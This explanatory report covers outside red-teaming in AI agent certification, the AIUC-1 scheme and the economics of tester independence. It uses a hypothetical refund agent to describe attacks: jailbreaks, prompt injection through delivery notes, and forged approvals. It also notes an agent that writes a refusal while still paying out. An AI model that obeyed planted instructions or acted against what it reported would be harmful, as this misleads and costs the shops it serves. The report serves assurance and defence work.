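# Independent red-teaming in vendor certification: the outside tester's role, independence and power to contest the tested configuration

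## What an outside tester does when a product is certified

In independent red-teaming for vendor certification, someone outside a company attacks its product before a certifier attests that the product meets a standard. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. Security firms have long sold this service to the owners of buildings and computer networks, often as penetration testing. They now also sell it for AI products, including agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as changing a booking or paying out money. A company that buys such a product can rarely examine it in depth, so it relies on the certificate. The certificate is of little use to that buyer if the tester had no freedom to attack, or if the tested product had different settings from the one the buyer runs.

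### Testing, certification and accreditation

Standards bodies define testing, auditing, certification and accreditation more strictly than everyday speech does. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a specified method. It produces data and a report, but no statement that the object meets a requirement. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented review of records and other information to establish how far requirements are met. In certification, a third party reviews the evidence and attests that a product, process, system or person meets the requirements. In accreditation, a higher body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent for particular tasks. The accreditor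 only declares its own compliance with the standard for accreditors, although accreditors also assess one another.

In these terms a red-team exercise is a test. The tester provides evidence and the certifier decides what follows from it, though one firm may do both jobs. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, and treats it as a branch of ordinary software testing. But Microsoft also has an in-house AI red team, whose leader spoke at the workshop behind Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), so the term isn't always limited to third parties. A common method has also been slow to develop. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned specification for red-teaming AI systems, was still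 at an early stage in April 2025.

### Who tests, and for whom

The vendor's own staff usually test first. They know the product best and have the deepest access to it. Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected at the Stanford HAI workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Hiring a contractor does not by itself answer that objection. If the vendor picks the targets, prescribes the methods and decides when the work is done, the contractor adds labour but no independent judgment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call an auditor independent only if it chooses the methods, defines what counts as success or failure, holds no direct financial stake in the company and does not depend on it for a material share of revenue. Their proposal concerns developers of the most capable AI models, not vendors of certified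 products, but the same tests of independence apply to both.

The labels "first party", "second party" and "third party" can be confusing because sources define them differently. In the Standards Portal's table, the supplier is the first party and the buyer is the second. A supplier may test its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party may certify or accredit. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) counts the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of invited red-teamers as second parties, and reserves "third party" for users, journalists and hackers who can report a flaw without an invitation. An outside tester in a certification is therefore a third party by the standards bodies' definition but closer to a second party by Longpre's, because the vendor has to give the tester access.

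Outsiders also do different jobs once inside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes these functions:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its argument from test results to safety conclusion.
- Robustness: the assessor applies methods of its own choosing to see whether the safety claims still hold. Adversarial testing, which is red-teaming under another name, belongs here.
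- Supplementation: the assessor lends the developer's team expertise or staff it lacks, for example a biologist who designs a test.

A certifier needs confirmation or robustness. Supplementation can make a product safer, but it leaves the vendor judging its own work with better-qualified help.

The parties to a certification want different things. The vendor wants a certificate that wins customers, and wants it quickly, at modest cost and without exposing its trade secrets. It also wants to learn of any flaw before a criminal does. The tester wants to find flaws, since a red-teamer who never does has little to sell, but also wants the next contract. These two aims can conflict under the usual vendor-pays arrangement, in which the vendor chooses and pays the tester. The certifier needs clients, and it needs decisions it can defend if an incident occurs later. The accreditor wants the testers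 and certifiers it has approved to be competent and impartial. The buyer, who has the least access, wants to know whether the product is safe as the buyer will use it.

### The refund agent and its configuration

Suppose a vendor sells online shops an AI customer-service agent. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's returns policy and can issue a refund without human approval. The vendor also supplies an input filter that screens incoming messages for attempts to manipulate the agent. Shops can switch the filter off, and some do because it also blocks some honest complaints. The attacker's goal is to get a refund that the shop does not owe.

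OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026), a buyer's guide from a software-security non-profit, separates chatbots from systems that call tools. The refund agent calls tools. A tester therefore has to watch the payments as well as the replies, because an agent may write a refusal and send the money anyway.

What the tester attacks is never just "the model". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a definition of configuration that fits certification well: "Exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name". OpenAI's list covers the model, its reasoning setting, the tools it can reach, the safeguards, the budget for the test and the harness, meaning the prompts, memory and control logic around the model. A product in customers' hands adds permissions, data and whatever settings the customers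 control. For the refund agent the parts might look like this:

| Part of the configuration | In the refund agent | Who can change it after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The language model that reads messages and picks actions | Vendor, or the vendor's model supplier |
| Reasoning setting | How much computation the model spends before acting | Vendor |
| Instructions | Standing text on tone and refund policy | Vendor and shop |
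| Harness | Software that passes on messages, keeps the history and retries failed steps | Vendor |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup; refunds up to a ceiling | Shop |
| Safeguards | Input filter; human approval above a set sum | Shop |
| Data | Order records, policy documents, past conversations | Shop and, through their messages, its customers |

The tester receives one configuration of the product, the tested configuration, while customers run deployed configurations, which may be nearly as numerous as the customers themselves. A tested configuration is representative if its results carry over to the deployed ones. Spring and Bawa note that small changes to configuration details can entirely change an AI system's outputs, so it is not safe to assume that the tested configuration is representative.

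### One engagement, from scope to surveillance

Work begins with the scope, the written statement of which product, configuration and risks the test covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety. The choice of threat matters just as much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a bank that must decide whether its red team will break into the building or talk its way past the staff. Lockpicks help with a break-in but look suspicious in a conversation, and a team equipped for the wrong threat can leave the bank with a false sense of security. At this stage the tester can propose risks, ask for the filter-off configuration to be in scope and decline the job if the vendor refuses. The vendor can withhold facts that would show the scope is too narrow, such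 as past fraud or the number of shops that run without the filter. Cost is another reason scopes may be narrow. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even the lightest of the audits they propose for frontier AI developers would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They want auditors to keep the right to widen the inquiry as problems appear.

Next the parties fix the configuration. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to settle their objective first and then match the conditions of practical use, such as those of a customer-facing application, as closely as they can. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, but the principle doesn't depend on the type of test. The tester can insist on a written record of every part in the table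 above and on a freeze while the test runs. The vendor can withhold its release plans, including a new model version due the week after the test ends. It may also give assurances without evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the system under evaluation matches the one in use, but their four-step scale of assurance includes that check only from the second step. At the first step, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says.

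The vendor largely controls how much access the tester gets. With black-box access, the tester can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer could. White-box access also exposes the model's internals, and some arrangements fall between the two. For the refund agent, it would be useful to have the filter's rules, the log of tool calls and a copy of the agent without its safeguards, which would show how much harm the agent could do if the filter failed. The tester can negotiate over the depth of access, the time allowed and the number of messages per hour. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is a developer's account of assessments that don't lead to a certificate. It describes default access to models intended for the public or ready for production, with more access where the evaluation requires it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw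 an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate reason, as financial auditors may. That gives the tester some leverage, provided the certifier respects the inference.

The tester has the most freedom during the attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual techniques: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), long conversations that gradually wear down a boundary, cases where two policies conflict, and rewordings of a request the model has learned to refuse. Against the refund agent, a tester might claim that the courier lost the parcel, then produce a "manager's approval" ten messages later, or plant an instruction in the delivery notes that the agent reads when it looks up the order. Skilled attackers also build tools. OpenAI reports that red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute found one attack pattern that worked across all the malicious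 cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for a test of its GPT-5.5 model, then used a coding agent to write a harness that reapplied the pattern turn after turn. At this point the vendor can withhold help, such as a list of known weaknesses, an engineer to restart a stalled test environment, or more time.

The vendor then sees a draft and may dispute it. Some objections are sound, for example that the refund was only queued and a later check would have stopped it. Others concern the configuration. The vendor may say that an attack worked only because the tester had turned the filter off, which the manual advises against. The tester can change the wording, or keep the finding and print the vendor's reply beside it. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting such replies and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration or a similar process that does not delay the audit. The vendor has the evidence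 that would settle an argument about the filter, which is how many shops have it turned off.

The vendor then repairs the product and the tester retests it. Penetration testers commonly work with a client through several rounds of fixes, and Brundage and colleagues see no conflict between that cooperation and an adversarial attitude to the product. A vendor in a hurry may block only the exact sentence the tester reported and leave the weakness in place. The tester influences the repairs by ranking the findings by severity and retesting with new variants of each attack. *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a Help Net Security news report on the OWASP criteria, mentions reproducible findings and human verification of serious ones as signs of a good provider, and stock lists of jailbreaks passed off as original work as a warning sign. Every repair creates a new configuration,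 and the vendor need not disclose what it changed, so parts of the product that passed the first round may no longer pass.

The report goes to the certifier, who decides whether to certify the product. The tester describes what was tested, what was excluded and why, but often can't control who reads that description. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, assessors must get written approval before publishing their work, and both their own work product and the terms of the agreement count as confidential information. A vendor can also ask for redaction, the removal of information before a report becomes public. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a working attack on a payment system should not circulate freely. But a shop owner may see only a badge on a website. If the agent was tested with its filter on, the tester's best chance of telling the shop owner is to have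 the certifier say so in the certificate.

Surveillance, the last step, means repeating some of the checks so that the certificate stays valid. For physical goods, an inspector can take samples from the market. Carnahan and Phelps cite radio transmitters, whose certifiers must obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace and report each year to the US Federal Communications Commission. A tester can't sample a shop's refund agent this way and needs either a customer's cooperation or the vendor's logs. The vendor also might not mention that anything has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and that it lapse or drop a grade when one of them changes materially. They concede that the field has not agreed on which changes are material. AIUC-1, a certification scheme written for AI agents,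 faces the same problem.

### Being in the room

Much of this can happen remotely, but it helps for the tester to sit with the vendor's engineers. Documents describe a design, which may differ from the running system, a limit the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its discussion of document reviews. On site, the tester can look at the settings screen, notice that the test account requires human approval for every refund above five dollars, ask whether any customer does that, and follow up on the answer immediately. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff about matters that the documents cover poorly. They also suggest on-site work as a way to show auditors material too sensitive to send out.

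The same closeness carries risks. Brundage and colleagues value outsiders partly because they resist groupthink, the tendency of close teams to suppress doubts, but a tester who spends months with one team may begin to share its assumptions. For example, if an engineer who has been helpful for two weeks says that nobody serious runs the agent without the filter, the tester may feel rude asking for the figures. Pressure can be more direct when a launch date is near. If the tester works on a company laptop, the vendor may also be able to watch the attacks as they happen and prepare for them, which is why Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence. They also recommend disclosing financial ties and setting cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend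 on an assessment's results. This removes the most obvious incentive to favour the vendor, but testers may still hope for future work or continued access.

### What a passed test establishes

A successful attack proves that the tested configuration has a weakness, but a failed one does much less to show that it is secure. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in good results, says that outcomes depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, that expert teams may miss new methods, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release. It also lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among common reasoning errors in safety arguments.

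Testers can also miss an attack because an AI system may respond differently to the same message on different occasions. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing fifty times in a row, if the attempts are independent. A fraudster with a script can make thousands of attempts. Testers cannot rely on a general method of proof either. Spring and Bawa point to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem allows proofs about particular programs, but red-teaming does not provide them.

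Test results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. In a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of offensive cyber skills that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the top budget. The evaluation measured the capabilities of AI systems, not the strength of safeguards, but a budget limits an attacker in much the same way. OpenAI concludes that a claim of robustness against expert misuse needs a test with the strongest credible attack under a stated budget. A weaker test supports a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting.

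If the refund agent passes with the filter on, that is evidence about shops that keep the filter on, but it may be weak evidence about shops that switch it off. A tester can calculate how much the risk differs only after testing both configurations. Brundage and colleagues give an example of suitably limited wording for their lowest level of assurance: "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence" of a particular dangerous ability. An honest statement about the refund agent would give the model version, the filter setting, the refund ceiling and the number of attempts, and would make clear to any shop that has switched the filter off that nobody had tested its configuration.

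## How AI agents are certified now: the AIUC-1 scheme

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that includes regular adversarial testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, AIUC's three founders were Rune Kvist, who had been the first product hire at the AI developer Anthropic; Brandon Wang, who had founded a consumer underwriting business; and Rajiv Dattani, who had led insurance work at McKinsey before joining METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They planned to offer standards, audits and liability cover together. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a report on security controls that software start-ups use to reassure large customers, and pointed out that independent bodies, not Toyota,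 crash-test cars.

AIUC submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in July 2026 in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The document includes the text of the AIUC-1 standard as of that month, with 51 requirements in force across six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most concern a policy, safeguard or log that the vendor should have, and a few of these are optional. Six call for outsiders to attack or measure the agent at least quarterly.

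### From scoping to the quarterly retest

The process starts with choosing which agent to certify. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first audit firm accredited for the scheme, explains that organisations with several agents usually begin with the riskiest, meaning those that decide most on their own, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. The scope also determines which requirements apply, depending on the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context. For example, an agent that can pay out money should face tests that a plain chatbot would not. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, a wiki page, AIUC added a questionnaire about capabilities to the scoping step in early 2026.

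AIUC's own staff carry out the next three steps. They compare the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures with the standard and identify the gaps. They then work with the vendor to close those gaps, which can require new policies or changes to the product. Once the gaps are closed, they attack the agent. An accredited auditor examines the evidence only after that, and determines whether the agent conforms. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

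The auditor supplies only part of the evidence for certification. BSI, the British standards body, also audits for the scheme, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's task as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC and Schellman both state that AIUC runs the adversarial tests, although Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, assigns them to the auditor. AIUC then reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate, so it is both the outside tester and the certifier.

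A certificate lasts twelve months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, recommends asking a vendor for the latest retest results because, as he writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a retest, so a buyer can't tell whether the certificate would lapse immediately, lapse after a grace period or stay in force while the vendor fixed the problem.

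### The attacks and the pass mark

The six requirements for outside tests cover more than security. In the table, the middle column follows the standard and the last column applies it to the refund agent.

| Outside test | What the tester looks for | Possible failure of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (B001) | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, manipulated wording, simulated malicious tool calls | It obeys a payment instruction hidden in a delivery note |
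| Harmful outputs (C010) | Angry or distressed replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias, deception | It lies about a customer's rights to end a complaint |
| Out-of-scope outputs (C011) | Talk outside the agent's job, such as politics or healthcare | It gives medical advice about a faulty heater |
| Customer-defined risk (C012) | Further high-risk outputs listed in the risk taxonomy for that agent | It promises a refund above the shop's ceiling |
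| Hallucinations (D002) | Invented information | It cites a 90-day returns window that does not exist |
| Tool calls (D004) | Unauthorised actions, restricted data, decisions beyond the agent's scope | It opens another customer's order |

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that the agent will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of its owner.

AIUC uses the example of an unauthorised refund to illustrate how the evidence should fit together. The control objective is that the agent uses only approved tools and stays within its transaction limits. The vendor supplies the settings that enforce those limits and records of the agent's tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report covers the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repair and retest, and the remaining risk. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control,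 so a vendor could omit it and still seek a certificate.

Mindgard says the test library has more than 5,000 scenarios, which are based on real incidents and expanded each quarter. The scenarios span categories of attack, and many are variants of the same technique. For example, an injected instruction may arrive in the user's message, in data that a tool returns or in another language. Human red-teamers add multi-step attacks that a scripted scenario can't reproduce.

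Even a perfect score on such a library would leave some risk. If an agent resisted 5,000 attacks drawn at random from those it would meet in use, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 such attacks would succeed. A fraudster who automated the attempts could still get through at that rate. The scenarios are also not a random sample, because they come from known failures and attackers search for new ones. For the refund agent, it would be more useful to know how many scenarios involved payments and how often the tester tried each one.

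The six requirements specify what to test and how often, but not what share of attacks may succeed, so it is unclear what counts as a pass. A threshold could appear in the more detailed controls or in the test plan for a particular agent, and AIUC assumes in its refund example that the report will contain acceptance criteria. Mindgard tells vendors to show either that their safeguards withstood the attacks or that they fixed the weaknesses and had them retested. An agent can therefore fail against an attack in week five and still be certified by week eight. The value of its certificate then depends on how varied the retest was.

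Zeltser warns that vendors can satisfy some controls that depend on judgement with documentation alone, and suggests looking closely at the safety and society domains. In the July 2026 text, the warning fits the society domain better, because that domain's two requirements, on cyber misuse and catastrophic misuse, allow a vendor to "implement or document" guardrails. The safety domain, by contrast, has three of the six outside tests.

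### Which agent the certificate covers

Zeltser's objection about scope starts with the standard's failure to define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide both whether a product qualifies and which of its agents to submit. The vendor has the same discretion over tools, data flows and deployment context. In its response to the FSB, AIUC did propose that the board's glossary define an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. The refund agent clearly meets that definition, but its vendor might still submit it with the input filter on, a $20 refund limit and a demo shop full of invented orders.

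According to Schellman, AIUC evaluates how the system performs in production, which should rule out testing a prototype. But the shops that use the refund agent all run it in production with different settings, so a test at one shop may not represent the others.

AIUC advised the FSB that an assessment of a bank's agent should define the complete configuration, including the production environment. In AIUC's view, testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the configured deployment is appropriately controlled. AIUC also suggested telling banks that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is appropriately configured and controlled. By the same reasoning, a vendor's AIUC-1 certificate does not show that a shop's own refund agent is safe. The shop has to test its own settings or compare them with the ones AIUC tested.

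Public records may not give the shop enough detail to make that comparison. Alpharun, which makes an AI coaching tool for sales staff, is listed in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) gives the company's name, a line about the product, the version of the standard and the date of the entry, but not the model version, tools, permissions or test results. The entry dates from the month the scheme launched, and a vendor may show its customers a much fuller report. AIUC advised the FSB that an assurance record could identify the configuration in scope, the date and scope of testing, any open findings and the events that should trigger reassessment. Zeltser advises buyers to check the report for the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows. If the scope says only "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover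 what the buyer uses.

AIUC-1 lets vendors choose whether to supply some of the most helpful documents: model cards, system documentation and a statement of how responsibility is divided between the platform and the company deploying it. A shop using the refund agent might learn from that statement that it has to keep the filter on.

The tested and deployed configurations can match more closely when a company certifies an agent for its own use. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG's certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's professionals to gather their expertise. KPMG both built the agent and runs it. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli said that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Other announcements describe the certified product more broadly. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports BlackLine's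 claim to be the first certified "agentic financial operations platform", and Fieldguide (2026) announced the first certificate for an AI platform for audit and advisory work. A platform can contain several agents, so its buyers have more to ask about what was tested.

Changes after the test raise the same question. AIUC's list of material changes, written for the FSB, includes a new model version, different prompts or guardrails, added tools, altered transaction authority or approval thresholds, and a new customer population. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected parts after such a change, but AIUC-1 itself requires the vendor to document which changes need formal review and to test those internally before deployment. The outside testers return at the next quarterly round unless someone asks for an earlier visit. If a vendor replaced the refund agent's model the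 day after a test, customers could run the new model for almost three months before any outsider attacked it.

### AIUC as tester, certifier and underwriter

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors close gaps, red-teams their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance linked to them. This concentration has one advantage, which is that vendors can't choose a more lenient tester, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every applicant.

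A vendor can look for a more lenient auditor. Zeltser points out that vendors choose their auditors, that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. These incentives are familiar wherever vendors pay for their own audits. Schellman answers that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, so its findings are free of conflicts of interest. But Schellman can stay out of consulting because AIUC does it. AIUC's staff advise on the repairs, test the repaired agent and then decide whether to certify it. If AIUC refuses a certificate, it disappoints a client and may have to admit that its own advice was inadequate.

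Auditors describe their role in different ways. The accounting firm Sensiba tells prospective clients that they will work with an accredited auditor throughout, including to "identify gaps". AIUC accredits every auditor, including Sensiba, which announced its accreditation as provisional. Zeltser observes that no external accreditation body backs the scheme, so its claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. Because AIUC decides who may audit, it is also awkward for an auditor to criticise AIUC's tests.

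Security researcher Zack Korman, as summarised by Zeltser, argues that this vertical integration creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser considers the chain of incentives the most consequential of the scheme's structural problems and compares it to credit ratings, where companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

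AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. Kvist had already made a broader case for insurance to Goldman, arguing that insurers track what goes wrong and can insist on safety measures, and that a safer agent could get better terms, much as a car with airbags does.

How far this answers the critics depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says AIUC is a managing general agent rather than a licensed insurer. Such a firm designs and prices policies and commits to cover on behalf of an insurer, which issues the policies and is liable for the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of AIUC's insurer partners. AIUC earns commission on the premiums and possibly an extra payment that depends on how well the insured business performs.

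If that account is right, AIUC pays none of the claims directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that the insurer collects $10 million in premiums and pays AIUC a basic commission of $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 bonus if claims stay low. If a run of failures then leads to $30 million in claims, the insurer pays all of it. AIUC loses its bonus, which is less than 2 per cent of the claims, but keeps the $1.5 million commission. It would lose more later if the insurer ended the partnership or customers stopped trusting the certificate. AIUC's share of the loss could be larger or smaller under the real commission terms.

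The insurer has much more at stake and could insist on stricter tests before covering an agent. That would help AIUC's case, but only for agents whose vendors buy a policy. Insurance is a separate purchase, and a weak certificate without a policy costs the insurer nothing. An insurer can also respond to a risky group of agents by raising premiums, capping payouts or excluding certain losses, none of which makes a certificate harder to get. AIUC disclosed to the FSB that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It warned that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can become a source of "correlated false confidence".

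Data on results could do more to settle the matter than arguments about incentives, but AIUC's response to the FSB, Schellman's guide and Zeltser's critique do not compare certified and uncertified agents on successful attacks, incidents or insurance claims. A simple comparison could mislead, since vendors that pay for certification may have been more careful from the start. A fairer study would test the same agents with attacks before and after their vendors prepared them for certification, and would include similar agents whose vendors had not applied.

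### AIUC-1, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

In a SOC 2 assessment, the model Kvist had in mind, licensed independent accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on revising those criteria, with a closing date of 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A SOC 2 report on the refund agent's vendor might show that only authorised staff can change the live system. It would not normally show whether a customer can talk the agent into paying, since agent-specific risks like this are outside SOC 2's scope, according to Zeltser.

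An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, governance structures and processes for managing its use of AI. A vendor could meet that standard and still sell an agent that accepts a forged approval from a manager. AIUC-1 tests for that failure directly, which is its main advantage over a management certificate. However, certifiers are better overseen under ISO/IEC 42001. For example, three bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, have accredited BSI to certify against it. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor has both certificates.

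In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The two parts complement each other, since an accountant can check who can raise the refund ceiling and a red-teamer can check whether the agent respects it. But adding a SOC 2 report does not by itself bring in a second tester to attack the agent, and an accountant's independence from the vendor does not separate AIUC's roles. A shop also could not tell from the report whether AIUC had tested the agent with the filter off.

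## Why a tester paid by the vendor may go easy: the economic theory

AIUC's critics and founders disagree about whether pleasing clients or avoiding losses matters more to the company. Economists who have modeled the same trade-off in credit ratings describe two ways of misleading a buyer. A tester may soften its report to keep a client, or a vendor may collect several honest reports and show only the best one.

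### When an honest report pays

Suppose a tester discovers that the refund agent pays out on forged approvals. If the tester reports the flaw, it may lose the vendor as a client. Let q be the chance of that and R the value of the vendor's future business, so that honesty costs the tester qR on average. If the tester hides the flaw and writes a false pass, somebody may find out. Let p be the chance of exposure and L the tester's loss when it happens, through lawsuits, lost accreditation or departing clients. Honest reporting then pays when

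pL ≥ qR

This simplified model assumes that the tester is indifferent to risk, cares only about money, and is sure to keep the client by giving a false pass. Many testers have professional pride, and a vendor that wants to fix its product may welcome bad news, which lowers q.

Take R = $300,000 and q = 0.5, so that honesty costs the tester $150,000 on average. If the chance of exposure, p, is 5 per cent, the loss from exposure, L, must reach $3 million before honesty pays, and a small red-teaming firm may not have $3 million to lose. Back-checks, in which a second tester independently repeats a sample of the work, could raise p to 25 per cent and cut the required loss to $600,000. If someone other than the vendor assigns the tester, q falls towards zero and a small penalty is enough. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tried both kinds of change.

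The same calculation applies to a tester who suspects that the tested configuration isn't representative. An objection may annoy the vendor as much as a bad finding would. But silence is safer for the tester than a false pass, because the report is still true of the configuration it tested. If a shop runs the refund agent without its filter and loses money, the tester can say it tested the agent with the filter on. With a 1 per cent chance that anyone blames the tester, L would have to reach $15 million for objecting to be worthwhile. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about testers who fail to object than about testers who lie.

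### What went wrong with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many securities backed by American mortgages, and later had to downgrade large numbers of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares AI evaluation to this case because developers of the most advanced models currently choose and pay their own evaluators.

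*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models how a credit rating agency chooses what to report. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, while bad ones default with a known probability. The agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer (the company selling the investment) then decides whether to buy the rating and publish it. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take every rating at face value. If the agency sees a bad signal, reports a good one and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

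Issuers in the model never buy a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. It tells the truth if the fee is smaller than its expected loss from a damaged reputation, which is the chance of default after a bad signal multiplied by the value of its future business. This is the honesty inequality with q = 1 and the current fee in place of R.

The temptation grows with the share of trusting investors, because an issuer can sell them a highly rated product at a high price and give the agency part of the gain. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in a boom, when investors check less and there are few defaults to expose a lie. They also expect agencies to favour large or regular issuers. In a two-period version of the model, the agency's reputation is worth only its second-period profits. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, those profits have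 to count 20 times as much as first-period profits to keep the agency honest. This is the same ratio as $3 million to $150,000 in the tester's case.

Evidence from other economists mostly fits the theory. Griffin and Tang studied collateralised debt obligations, which are pools of debt sold in slices of differing risk, and found that 98.6 per cent of the AAA slices did not meet the rating agencies' own reported standard for AAA. He, Qian and Strahan found that, among mortgage securities sold during the boom of 2004–2006, those from larger issuers lost more value than those from small issuers. Neither pattern proves that agencies lied for money, because the products were new and an honest agency with little data could also have been too optimistic.

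Two differences affect how far the comparison carries over to AI. A false pass on the refund agent may be harder to expose than an inflated rating, because a default is public and has a date, while a fraudulent refund may look like any other refund. But a shop can attack its own copy of the agent for a modest sum, whereas an investor could hardly inspect thousands of mortgages.

### How honest tests can mislead

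Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without the upward bias of the 2000s, so payment alone does not explain the timing. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) offers an explanation in which every agency is honest. Each agency in the model makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer can look at several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before it auctions the asset. If the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree and the issuer gains little by shopping for ratings. If it is complex enough, the ratings differ more and the best one can be well above the truth. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the growing complexity of assets triggered the inflated ratings.

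If errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a vendor shows only the best of k results, that result overstates the true value on average by about 0.85 standard deviations for k = 3, 1.16 for k = 5 and 1.54 for k = 10.

Suppose the refund agent truly resists 90 per cent of attacks, and a certifier requires it to resist at least 95 out of 100 in a test. The agent has about a 6 per cent chance of passing a single test by luck. If the vendor commissions ten independent tests, the probability of at least one pass rises to about 45 per cent. If the vendor then submits a passing result, the certificate will be wrong even though every tester reported accurately. The bias is smaller when testers use similar attack libraries, because their errors overlap. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the amount by which the best of ten results is expected to exceed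 the true rate falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations. But testers with similar libraries are also more likely to miss the same flaw.

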